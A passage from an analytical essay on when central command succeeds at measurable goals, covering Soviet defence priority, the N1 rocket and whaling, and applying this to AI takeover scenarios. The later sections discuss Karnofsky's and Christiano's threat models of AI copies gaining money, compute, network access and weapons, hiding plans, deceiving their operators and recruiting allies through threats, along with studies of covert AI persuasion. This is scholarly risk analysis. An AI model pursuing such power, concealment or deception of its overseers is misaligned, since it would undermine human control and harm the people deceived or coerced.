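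*maximise y₁, subject to y₂ ≥ D*

Here *y₁* is civilian output, *y₂* is military output and *D* is the military target. Suppose the economy makes 100 units in a normal year and 80 in a bad one, and *D* is 30. Civilians get 70 units in the normal year and 50 in the bad one. So when total output falls by 20 percent, civilian output falls by 29 percent and military output stays the same.

Ericson's models predict that military plants will hit their targets year after year while civilian output fluctuates. Military plants will also keep spare capacity for bad years, which lowers their output per worker and per machine. He calls such a system effective but inefficient. Civilians bear most of the burden, which makes the military plants look better than they are.

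Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991), in *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*, worked out an example with four sectors: defence, heavy industry, light industry and infrastructure, such as transport. The numbers are invented, but each sector needs inputs from some of the others, as in a real economy. They then reduced the capacity of infrastructure and compared different rules for sharing out the shortage. For a 10 percent loss of capacity, their figures imply these results:

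| Output | Plan | Defence first, then heavy industry | Equal percentage cuts | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Investment goods | 30 | 34.5 | 27 | 31.5 |
| Consumer goods | 50 | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 86.5 | 90 | 95.5 |

When defence comes first, a 10 percent shortage in one sector cuts consumer goods by 36 percent. Investment rises, because light industry is too short of transport to use all the materials that heavy industry makes for it. If officials cared only about total output, defence would take the whole cut, since it needs the most infrastructure per ruble of output. The order in the example roughly follows a list of supply priorities that a Soviet journal printed in 1967, with military production first, current industrial production second and consumption third.

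The example produces plenty of guns and too few shoes regardless of how easy either is to measure, which seriously challenges the explanation from measurable goals. The priority explanation also has some historical support. Alexander notes that for about 25 years Soviet leaders moved defence managers and methods into civilian industry, hoping for similar results. From mid-1987 they began to transfer resources and supply priority as well, presumably because the methods had not been enough.

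However, priority explains quantity better than quality. A factory with the best steel in the country can still make bad guns, as the military agents' rejection rates showed.

Priority also depends on measurement more than it seems to. *D* is a number, and officials can send extra steel to make up a shortfall only if they know there is one. They also have to control where the steel goes. Hildebrandt and Staugaard consider what happens when the fixers factories employed to find scarce supplies get hold of infrastructure that officials had meant for defence. The army then misses its target, although it still officially has priority. Some of the infrastructure also lies idle, because the materials light industry needed alongside it went elsewhere.

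A government cannot give priority to everything. Hildebrandt and Staugaard cite a Soviet economist who estimated that special programmes might take up to a quarter of the resources for economic development and thought a larger share would defeat their purpose. They suspect that the system eventually undermined itself anyway, because modern weapons needed the advanced civilian industries that defence had deprived of resources.

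### A single aim

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that planning a whole economy requires a complete ranking of everyone's needs, on which people in a free society will never agree. He treated war as an exception, because nearly everyone accepts that survival comes first. Lionel Robbins made a similar distinction in *The Economic Problem in Peace and War* (1947). According to the biography *Lionel Robbins*, he led the British government's economic advisers from 1941 to 1945 and helped to create the country's total war economy. He argued that in total war the state has one overriding aim and buys most of what that aim requires, so officials can rank different uses of steel by how much they help to win. In peacetime millions of people want different things, and officials have no agreed way to rank them.

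The Soviet Union after the German invasion of June 1941 is one of the clearest cases of a state giving priority to a single aim. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, writes that official priorities became "simplified in the extreme". Between 1940 and 1942 the defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 percent, of fuel and power from 19 to 75 percent, and of transport from 11 to 44 percent. Output per worker in the main arms industries at least doubled.

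Some of that gain may have come from a change in what people wanted. In peacetime, managers hid spare capacity to make next year's bonus easier to earn. Harrison thinks many of them stopped when they cared more about beating the invader. In terms of the multitask model, the agents' aims had moved closer to the principal's.

But Harrison also found that productivity rose in the arms industries of all the great powers, mainly because factories switched from small batches to mass production and used their spare capacity. Productivity fell in Soviet coal mining, as it did in British, German and Japanese mining. Soviet miners presumably wanted to win the war as much as arms workers did, so a shared aim can't be the main reason for the difference.

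Agreement on victory also left open how much steel should go to tanks and how much to locomotives. By the end of 1941, total industrial output had fallen to half its pre-war level and rail shipments to about a third. The arms factories depended on civilian industry for power, metals and transport, and production of aircraft, shells and medium and heavy tanks fell. Only light tanks and certain guns made up for it. Enemy occupation and the evacuation of factories caused much of this collapse, but Harrison thinks the measures taken to save the arms industry harmed the rest of the economy further. Even with a single aim, officials faced Hayek's knowledge problem, because they had to find out which shortage was about to stop the railways.

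### Known technology

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that the decisive difference is between catching up and exploring. In his view, central bureaucracies are good at spreading existing technology, while new technology comes from many people trying different things. He sees the same pattern outside the Soviet Union. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things rather than new products. Japan then fell behind when the advantage shifted to software. French planners also did well while progress was predictable, but could not keep up once computers arrived.

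This explanation overlaps with the one based on measurable goals. Frey thinks Soviet planners struggled with new technology partly because they had no benchmarks for judging factories. If an American furnace of a certain size makes 500 tons of steel a day, a minister can ask why his own furnace of that size makes only 300. But nobody knows what a good result would be for a product that doesn't exist yet. Known technology therefore makes progress easier to measure, and it also saves engineers from having to invent things.

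Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight count against the claim that command cannot work at the technological frontier, since no country had previously put a satellite or a person into orbit. Soviet engineers started from captured German rockets but had gone well beyond them by 1957. Command may be able to reach the frontier when there is an obvious test of success, such as a satellite signal that anyone with a radio can hear.

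### Where the explanations disagree

To tell measurability and priority apart, it helps to sort projects by both.

| | Success is easy to check | Success is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **High priority** | *Both predict success.* The atomic bomb worked at its first test in 1949. The N1 moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. | *Priority predicts success and measurability predicts failure.* Microelectronics had strong support from 1962 but was still behind the West in the 1980s. |
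| **Low priority** | *Measurability predicts success and priority predicts failure.* Whaling fleets met catch targets from the late 1940s to the 1970s but destroyed the stocks they depended on. | *Both predict failure.* Some shoes still needed repair within weeks in 1957. |

Microelectronics, whaling and the N1 are all hard to classify when examined closely. The two explanations make different predictions about microelectronics and whaling, so those cases should be the most informative. Both explanations seem to predict the N1's outcome incorrectly.

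The atomic bomb is the easiest case to classify but the least informative, because the project had every advantage that anyone has proposed as the explanation for success. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949, and the explosion left no doubt that it worked. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, describes a project with almost limitless resources, help from the security services and no competing design teams. Its physicists also had a known technology, because the first Soviet bomb largely copied an American plutonium design that spies had supplied. Siddiqi complains that people have often treated the project as typical of big Soviet science, when it was the exception.

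### Microchips and whales

In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev backed a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, which Frey describes as an attempt at a Soviet Silicon Valley. The armed forces badly wanted its products, but priority was not enough to make Soviet chips as good as Soviet tanks. Alexander reports particularly severe problems with advanced electronics, sensors and computers in the weapons of the 1980s. He thought the Soviet Union could not create a microelectronics industry by command, through the kind of campaign that had produced nuclear weapons and long-range rockets.

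This counts against priority as a sufficient explanation. Whether it supports the measurability explanation depends on what someone has to measure. A technician can test in seconds whether a finished chip works, and the yield is the percentage of chips in a batch that work. In that sense, chips are easier to check than shoes.

But a ministry that learned the yield was 10 percent would not know why. The cause might be dust, a furnace a few degrees too hot or an impure chemical from a supplier in another ministry. Reliability takes longer to measure, because a chip that works today may fail next year. Alexander blames the need for high precision and for inputs from many sources, needs the Soviet economy had long struggled to meet. So a ministry could check the final product fairly easily, but not the hundreds of steps that led to it.

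A lack of known technology explains part of the failure, but only if known technology includes knowing how to manufacture the product. Soviet engineers often copied American chips, so they knew the designs worked, but a design doesn't show how clean the production room has to be. By the time a Soviet factory had learned to make one chip reliably, American firms were selling a better one.

Whaling had a much lower priority for resources than missiles or chips, and the catch was easy to count and weigh. The fleets had targets for gross output, which they generally met, and crews earned bonuses for beating them. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated from Soviet records that the fleets caught about 534,000 whales from 1948 to the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union left about 180,000 of these out of its reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Southern Hemisphere,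 the fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported 2,710.

If success means meeting the target, whaling supports measurability over priority, because a fairly low-priority industry met its target. But the industry failed to provide a lasting supply of useful products, if that is the measure of success, because hurried crews wasted much of their catch and the fleets hunted several whale populations close to extinction. As with the Prussian spruce forests, officials measured the harvest but not what it depended on.

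Whaling targets were also easier to meet because the technology was old and the whales were free until they ran out. British and Norwegian companies had already killed huge numbers for profit, so this kind of failure doesn't require a command economy. A command economy probably made the failure last longer, though, because a Soviet captain still had to fulfil the plan after whales had become too scarce to cover the cost of fuel, when a private company would have had a reason to stop.

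### The moon rocket

Few governments have set a goal as easy to check as landing a person on the Moon. James Scott named space exploration among the jobs that central direction does best. Yet the N1, the rocket meant to carry a Soviet cosmonaut to the Moon, never reached orbit. RussianSpaceWeb dates its four failures to February 1969, July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. The Soviet government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, after spending about 4.5 billion rubles on it.

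The N1 refutes the idea that a clear final goal is enough, but it is much weaker evidence against the rival explanations, because its priority was mostly nominal. Khrushchev had promised to find whatever resources the Moon required. But NASA's *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of the engineer Boris Chertok, reports that the defence ministry had practically stopped paying for construction at the launch site. Officials advised the designers to understate the cost to avoid frightening the Politburo. One of them suggested first starting production of four rockets a year, since hardly anyone would then dare to shut the project down. In January 1965 the defence minister said flatly that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. The N1 never met Ericson's definition of a true priority, which is a target that officials must not sacrifice when difficulties arise.

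The rocket's builders also did not share a single aim. A review in 1962 named defence as its main purpose, although the armed forces could think of no use for it. A decree made the Moon landing the main space mission only in August 1964, with the first test flight due in 1966 and the landing in 1967 or 1968. Meanwhile the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had fallen out over fuel with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which could lift more, while Glushko wanted toxic chemicals that could be kept in a missile for years, ready for launch. When a commission sided with Korolev, Glushko refused to build the engines and spent years promoting rival rockets. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau was known for aircraft engines.

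The technology was also new. Kuznetsov's engines used a highly efficient cycle that American engineers had avoided because they thought they couldn't make it work. Siddiqi relates that Kuznetsov did. His team kept improving the engines after the N1 program ended, an American company bought about three dozen of them in the 1990s, and two powered an Antares rocket in 2013. Another Antares exploded in October 2014 after one of the old engines failed. Still, the engines' later use suggests that they were difficult but workable, and that the N1 mostly lacked time and testing.

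### A clear finish line and a way to see progress

It would be easy to tell whether a cosmonaut had stood on the Moon, but in 1965 nobody could know whether the rocket's first stage would work. The stage had 24 engines in the original design and 30 in the final one, arranged around a base about 15 metres across. It was too big to move by rail, so workers had to weld and assemble it at the launch site in Kazakhstan. Firing all its engines together on the ground would have required an enormous test stand there.

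Korolev wanted to avoid the expense of a first-stage test stand, and with his consent officials struck it from the 1962 decree. Leonid Voskresensky, who was in charge of Korolev's testing, was furious and demanded stands for every stage. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the main rocket test centre near Moscow, agreed with him, but they lost the argument. Engineers tested engines separately and later fired the second and third stages whole, but they never fired a complete first stage before it flew. RussianSpaceWeb calls this fatal for the entire programme, and Siddiqi also lists it among the causes of failure.

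Testing engines one at a time shows little about how 30 of them will run together. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working for the whole flight, the chance that all 30 will work is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. That assumes the engines don't affect each other, but engines on one rocket share fuel lines and shake the same frame. The N1 could fly without every engine, because a control system could shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it. But that system was also new and could be fully tested only in a launch.

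The leadership did have one simple measure of progress, the official timetable, and it was worthless. The 1962 decree called for flights to begin in 1965. Vladimir Barmin, who was building the launch pad, pointed out that he had until 31 December of that year to finish it, which left no time for a launch. According to Chertok, everyone in the chain of command knew that the project needed at least three more years, but nobody dared to ask for them, so the government moved the date back by one year.

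Early tests can make a project much cheaper, even when its final target is equally clear without them. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which costs 1 million rubles and has an 80 percent chance of success. If engineers can test each step as they finish it, they repeat only the failed ones, and the whole project costs 12.5 million on average. Now suppose they have the same target but can test only the finished product, and a failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. The chance that all ten steps succeed is about 11 percent, so they need more than nine complete attempts on average, at a total cost of about 93 million.

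Real failures are more informative than this, since engineers can study the wreckage and the radio data. Still, the N1's engineers saw the first stage run only four times in almost four years. The bomb's designers could check their work along the way, for example with a reactor that sustained a chain reaction in December 1946, nearly three years before the test. NASA fired the complete first stage of its moon rocket, the Saturn V, on the ground in 1965, and the rocket reached orbit on its first attempt in 1967. But the Saturn V had only five first-stage engines and a much larger budget, so ground tests were not the only difference.

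For a project that nobody has done before, early tests probably matter more than a clear final target, because they let the leadership change course in time, while the target lets it judge success only afterwards. In mass production there is little difference between the two, because every finished tank is also a test for the next one. This may be why command did better at mass-producing tanks than at building its first moon rocket.

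Early tests help only if a step that passes them brings the project closer to its goal, and the N1's engine tests didn't guarantee that. Rewarding people for passing the tests also brings back the multitask problem.

### Goals that are easier for everyone

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, proposed three rules in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008) for deciding when technology is likely to solve a social problem:

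- The technology itself should contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives it, whereas a method of teaching children to read depends heavily on the teacher and the class.
- People should be able to judge the effects by fairly unambiguous criteria. It is easier to agree on whether a child has caught measles than on whether a school is good.
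- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about criteria is close to the claim about measurable goals, and their rule about a technical core is close to the explanation from known technology. They treat the rules as conditions that work together, which fits the Soviet cases better than choosing a single cause. The bomb met all three conditions. The N1 had a clear criterion but an unproven core, and in microelectronics the core kept changing.

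Their rules aren't specific to command economies, though. Private firms and democratic governments also find it easier to succeed with vaccines than with schools. Command economies may therefore seem especially good at measurable goals partly because such goals are easier for everyone. The better question is whether command economies fall less far behind market economies when the goal is measurable. Soviet weapons were much closer to Western ones in quality than Soviet shoes were, which suggests that they do, but weapons also had priority, which could also explain the difference.

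### Which projects people remember

The Soviet government hid the N1 for about two decades. In 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians had never been in the race to the Moon. Soviet readers learned of the rocket in August 1989, when *Izvestiia* published an article that the censors had repeatedly blocked. The true whaling figures came out only in the 1990s. A list of great Soviet projects drawn up in 1980 would have included the bomb, Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, but it would have missed the N1 and whaling, which are two of the most useful cases.

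Secrecy of this kind can make measurable targets appear to help projects succeed even if they don't. Imagine 20 high-priority projects, ten with results that anyone can check and ten without, where half of each group succeed. The government hides its failures and boasts about its successes, but outsiders believe only the boasts they can check. People will then remember five projects, all successful and all measurable, even though the other ten projects succeeded just as often.

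Leaders may also choose goals because they can measure them. Khrushchev could show the world a satellite, but not a slightly better school system. If measurable goals attract money, comparing only projects with equal funding will understate the value of measurability, because the comparison leaves out the funding it helped to win. Priority also led to measurement. Weapons projects received money for checking because they had priority, so a historian may credit measurement with what priority achieved.

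There is also a bias in the other direction, because failures at goals that are hard to measure are probably missing from the record. When a campaign to make workers more loyal or managers more honest achieves nothing, officials can report that it went well. Such a failure leaves no wreckage to find later, whereas a rocket explosion like the N1's is an obvious failure even if the government conceals it for twenty years.

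## Which steps to power can be measured

Anyone with a radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit. Gaining control of a country or the whole world involves many tasks, and only some of them have a test that clear.

Holden Karnofsky describes a set of such tasks in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumes a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. In his example, training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, a workforce equal to roughly 6 percent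 of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and use it to run more copies.

Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate with each other. To succeed, they would need money, human allies, access to other people's computer systems, and more computing capacity, with somewhere to run it that people couldn't shut down. They would also need weapons of their own or control of someone else's, and they would have to hide much of this until they were strong enough to fight. Each of these is a *subgoal of power*, an intermediate aim that someone pursues because it helps them gain control.

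The success of such a plan would depend on far more than measurement, but a leader who commands a large group, whether a person or an AI, has to know if the orders are succeeding. That requires something to count, a way to check the count without trusting whoever did the work, and results early enough to change course. The table gives a rough assessment of Karnofsky's subgoals against these requirements, and of legitimacy, which human rulers usually need as well.

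| Subgoal | What a leader could count | Could the leader check it in time? | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank balance | Yes, within a day | Whether banks will pay and sellers will sell |
| Computing capacity | Working chips and their speed | Yes, within minutes | Who can cut the power |
| Number of copies | Copies running | Yes, at once | Whether extra copies add anything |
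| Access to networks | Systems under control | Usually | Whether the defenders have noticed |
| Weapons | Weapons that pass a test | Yes, with enough inspectors | How they would do in battle |
| Territory | Area held | Yes, by going there | Whether the residents will resist |
| Persuasion | Changes in opinions, votes or gifts | Partly | Whether the change lasts |
| Loyalty | Orders obeyed | Often only in a crisis | What people would do if disobeying were safe |
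| Legitimacy | Poll ratings, taxes paid | Often only in a crisis | Whether people comply out of belief or fear |
| Secrecy | Known leaks | No | Leaks that the other side is keeping quiet about |
| Opponents' reaction | Troop movements, public threats | Often too late | Decisions they haven't made yet |

### Money, computers and copies

Money is the easiest subgoal to check, because a leader or a judge could verify it from a bank statement. But money is useful only if people will accept it for what the holder needs. A Soviet factory director with plenty of rubles still needed authorisation to buy steel. A founder with shares worth $10 billion on paper couldn't sell them all in a week at that price, and a government can freeze a bank account in an afternoon. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on AI risk, makes this distinction, classing increasing one's wealth on paper as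 easy to measure and increasing one's effective control over resources as hard.

Computing capacity has the same weakness. A leader can measure a new machine's speed within minutes by running a standard program. Karnofsky's copies, however, need machines that people can't simply unplug, and nobody can fully test whether a site is safe from shutdown until somebody tries to shut it down. Ten thousand fast chips are of little use in a conflict if the owner of the building would cut the power when the police asked.

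Copies are easy to count, but a group of them can be much less capable than its size suggests. Suppose a leader asks 101 advisers a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the advisers are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. The copies would be much more useful for work that the leader can divide among them, such as searching a million documents.

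### Networks, weapons and territory

An attempt to break into a computer network usually has a clear result, because the intruder either can or can't control a given machine. Someone who builds a practice network can score every attempt on it, since they know in advance what counts as success.

It is harder to tell how long the access will last. An intruder in a real company could count the machines it controlled but might not know that the security team had already spotted it.

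Weapons are easy to count, and a determined buyer can also check their quality, as the Soviet army did with 20,000 inspectors. But Karnofsky's copies wouldn't necessarily have to win a war. He thinks it might be enough at first to have so much destructive potential that governments hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. A leader can't tell from an inventory of weapons when the copies have enough, because that depends on what other people fear.

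Anyone can visit a town and see whose soldiers hold the territory, but the soldiers can't see what the residents will do once the troops leave. This limit applies to James Scott's account of collectivization as a success at control, and American officers encountered it when they tried to score the security of Vietnamese villages.

### Persuasion has a quick measure and a slow one

Researchers have measured persuasion in some detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on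 average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence. A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs the donor money.

A leader could therefore measure persuasion within minutes. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A leader who relied on the immediate ratings would have overestimated AI's lasting effect on opinions nearly sevenfold. AI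 was ahead of the human persuaders both times, so a leader could have used the immediate ratings to pick the best persuader, but not to estimate how many people would still agree by election day.

Rewarding immediate changes of opinion would also be risky. Much of AI's lead came from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. A persuader with this target would have little reason to be truthful, which is another example of the multitask problem.

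These were open attempts to persuade people who had agreed to talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

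An effect of 1 point is also very hard to detect. If opinion is evenly split, a pollster who asks one yes-or-no question needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point change. Fewer than 100 in each group are enough for a 21-point change. Researchers can manage with fewer people by using finer scales and asking the same people before and after. A secret campaign would also have to ask its targets for their opinions without making them suspicious.

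Open persuasion is easier to measure, but it gives people a chance to resist. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and letting them read its instructions, weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues studied. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a general warning helps people resist. If such warnings became common, a leader's figures from last year would overstate what the same persuaders could do now.

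Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats the best human persuaders in studies but finds no evidence that this has carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve. The lack of evidence is suggestive, but a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence. A simpler explanation is that people pay less attention outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants were taking a paid survey and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention, so the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

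### Loyalty, legitimacy and secrecy

A leader can count how many orders people obeyed, but both loyal and frightened people obey while disobedience is dangerous. The two groups behave differently only once disobeying becomes safe, so some rulers have learned during a coup what their officers really thought.

Rewarding signs of loyalty can make them less reliable as evidence. Christiano argues that if people give more influence to AI systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence.

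Copies of one AI system might avoid the problem. In a comment on Christiano's essay, one reader suggested that AIs could become clones of each other or merge their goals, and so avoid many of the difficulties people face in working together. In the multitask model, too, a principal doesn't need incentives if the agents already share its aims. Shared aims would remove the need to measure loyalty, but they wouldn't make it measurable, and a person commanding the copies would still need to know that they shared that person's aims and not just each other's. The copies would also need human allies, whom Karnofsky imagines them recruiting through promises, deception and threats. An ally who joined because of a threat has good reason to change sides when the threat weakens.

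Legitimacy means that people accept a leader's right to rule, so most of them obey without a guard watching. Opinion polls measure it reasonably well where people can safely say what they think. Where they can't, a 95 percent approval rating may show only that people know which answer is safe. Tax payments and voter turnout have the same flaw, since people may also pay or vote out of fear.

Secrecy is harder still to measure, because a leader finds out when it fails but not when it succeeds. If nobody has exposed the plan, it may have gone unnoticed, or investigators may be quietly watching to see who else is involved. Checking on subordinates also puts secrecy at risk, since an investigator might find any report sent to the leader. Karnofsky imagines copies that seem to work hard for the company that runs them but really use its servers for their own ends. Subordinates who can fool the company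 like this could probably fool their own leader too.

All of this effort has to be large enough relative to the other side's, and the other side can change its mind. Suppose a group has 60 units of strength and faces five rivals with 20 each. It can defeat any two of them, but not all five at once. The leader can know all six numbers exactly and still not know whether to attack, because the result depends on how many rivals will join forces. Karnofsky points out that people in revolutions and civil wars can turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He uses this to argue that humans might not be able to act on the warning signs of an AI revolt in time. By the same reasoning, the AIs might not foresee how fast humans would unite against them.

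### Adding it up into one number

Even with a good measure for every subgoal, a leader would need some common scale for power to decide whether, say, another $1 billion was worth a greater risk of discovery.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The agents it studies act in simplified worlds, where a map shows every possible situation and the moves between them.

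Suppose an agent is at a dead end with only one possible outcome. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so give the outcome a random value between 0 and 1. On average it is worth 1/2. Now let the agent choose between two outcomes, each with its own random value. It will pick the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With *n* outcomes to choose from, the average is:

*n / (n + 1)*

Three options are therefore worth 3/4 and nine are worth 9/10. More options help on average, whatever the agent turns out to want, but each new one adds less than the last.

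Turner and colleagues proved that when the map has certain symmetries, keeping more options open is best for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore best for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

This supports the view that power is measurable, at least in principle. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that money, energy and computing capacity can increase power in a similar sense, because they make an agent more likely to succeed at almost anything it tries. If so, the resources that are easiest to count are also fairly good guides to power.

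But Turner and colleagues' number requires a complete map of what could happen, which exists for Pac-Man and not for politics. Tarsney also proved that, without some knowledge of what agents want, no ranking of every situation by power can reliably predict which one they will prefer. His proof uses a choice like this one, with four possible outcomes:

- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
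- In position B, the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a chance of 1/6.

An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose A, where the disaster can't happen, over B, where it has a 1/6 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose B, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives more power in general. A leader choosing between a safer hiding place and a larger army faces a similar problem.

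The ranking becomes much clearer near the top. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome it likes, so no agent of the kind Tarsney studies could do better in another position, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. We can therefore use his definitions to identify a complete winner, but often not to tell which of many rivals is ahead. Similarly, the N1's engineers knew what would count as success but had no good way to tell how close they were to it.

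(*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that even if power would help with many goals, agents may not be willing to sacrifice everything else to get it. That matters a great deal for whether AI systems would seek power, but not for whether anyone could measure it.)

### Influence that nobody measures

Christiano's essay gives a different reason to think that power could grow through easily measured goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works. The same method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no quick signal that he has reached the right answer. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. In his first scenario, companies keep getting better at pursuing profit and police forces at reducing complaints, until the figures no longer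 reflect what people wanted and people have gradually lost control.

His second scenario concerns systems that seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to perform well, since people give more responsibility to systems that do. Such systems could spread even if nobody set a target for influence, much as companies focused on growth come to make up more of an economy. If this is right, systems can gain power through selection without anyone measuring it, though a leader couldn't use selection to decide when to act.

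The same essay also gives examples of power that people think they have but don't. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in hugely profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. He also imagines generals who give an order and find that their largely automated army ignores it. Until then, every chart of budgets and equipment would have shown them in control.

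Critics say the first scenario assumes human reasoning will stay about as good as it is now. They argue that people could use AI to reason better, notice when a figure had become misleading, and undo the damage. Christiano agrees that people will manage this for a while, but thinks the job will eventually become too complicated for them and they will have to hand it to systems that themselves learn by trial and error on something easy to measure. Which side is right depends on whether AI can help as much with hard-to-measure goals as with easy-to-measure ones. So far, developers have mostly trained AI agents on tasks where the results can be checked reliably.

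Another critic objected that the word "influence" hides how such a story would end, with AI systems in control of the armed forces. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. This makes the last stage of his second scenario easier to measure than the word suggests, because drones can be counted. But the count would reassure leaders only if they also knew whose orders the drones would follow.

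### Strategy and its weak signals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that AI's advantage will be greatest in work that people can judge on its own merits. Other engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with much confidence until the company has carried it out. A plan to take over the world is more like the company's strategy.

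They give two main reasons. First, extra skill helps less the further ahead anyone tries to predict. In weather forecasting, for example, complex models easily beat simple rules for next week but not for next year. Second, learning is harder when the reward comes only at the end. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will complete a 50-step plan only about once in 200 attempts, so it will rarely see what success looks like. Someone who has just lost a war also can't go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can.

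They also doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulating people. In the persuasion experiments, however, AI beat some of the best debaters in the world, which is evidence against this view for short conversations. Most of the effect faded within months, which fits their broader point about long horizons.

One reader replied that an AI would need to find only one strategy that people couldn't counter, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. The logic is fair, but the reply doesn't explain how the AI would recognise that strategy before trying it. A second reader thought Barak and Edelman had the professions the wrong way round. Mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades before anyone knows whether it will work, while many chief executives care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

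Their argument is also weaker when a long plan has tests along the way. A learner that can check each of the 50 steps doesn't have to wait for the end, just as rocket engineers with a test stand don't have to wait for a launch. Money, computing capacity and access to networks can all be checked along the way, but loyalty, secrecy and opponents' reactions mostly can't, so the argument applies to them almost fully.

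The checks would also help defenders, who can count patched systems as easily as attackers can count compromised ones. Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI tools for short-term tasks of their own, such as proving that important software is secure.

Elections and shareholders' votes are another exception, because they are contests for power with an exact measure. The count decides who gets power because nearly everyone has agreed in advance to obey the winner. Someone who seizes power by breaking that agreement can no longer rely on the count, and has to find out by other means who will obey.

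## What happened when rulers and armies measured control by numbers

An army fighting for control of a country can count means, such as bombs dropped, or outcomes, such as enemy soldiers killed. Whether these bring it closer to winning depends partly on an opponent who recruits, builds and changes plans. The American war in Vietnam and the German submarine campaign of the Second World War are good tests of such counts, because both left detailed records and in both the side with the encouraging figures lost.

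### The body count

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson sent around 200,000 troops to South Vietnam, whose government was fighting the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. American commanders wanted to reach a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong lost more people to death and defection than it recruited. They had no front line to move forward, so the army relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead its units reported.

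Suppose units report 10,000 enemy dead in a month when the enemy gains 8,000 recruits. By that count, the enemy has shrunk by 2,000. But if 3,000 of the reported dead were civilians or were made up, the enemy has grown by 1,000. If the dead civilians' relatives then join the insurgents, the army can kill more people every month and still face a growing enemy.

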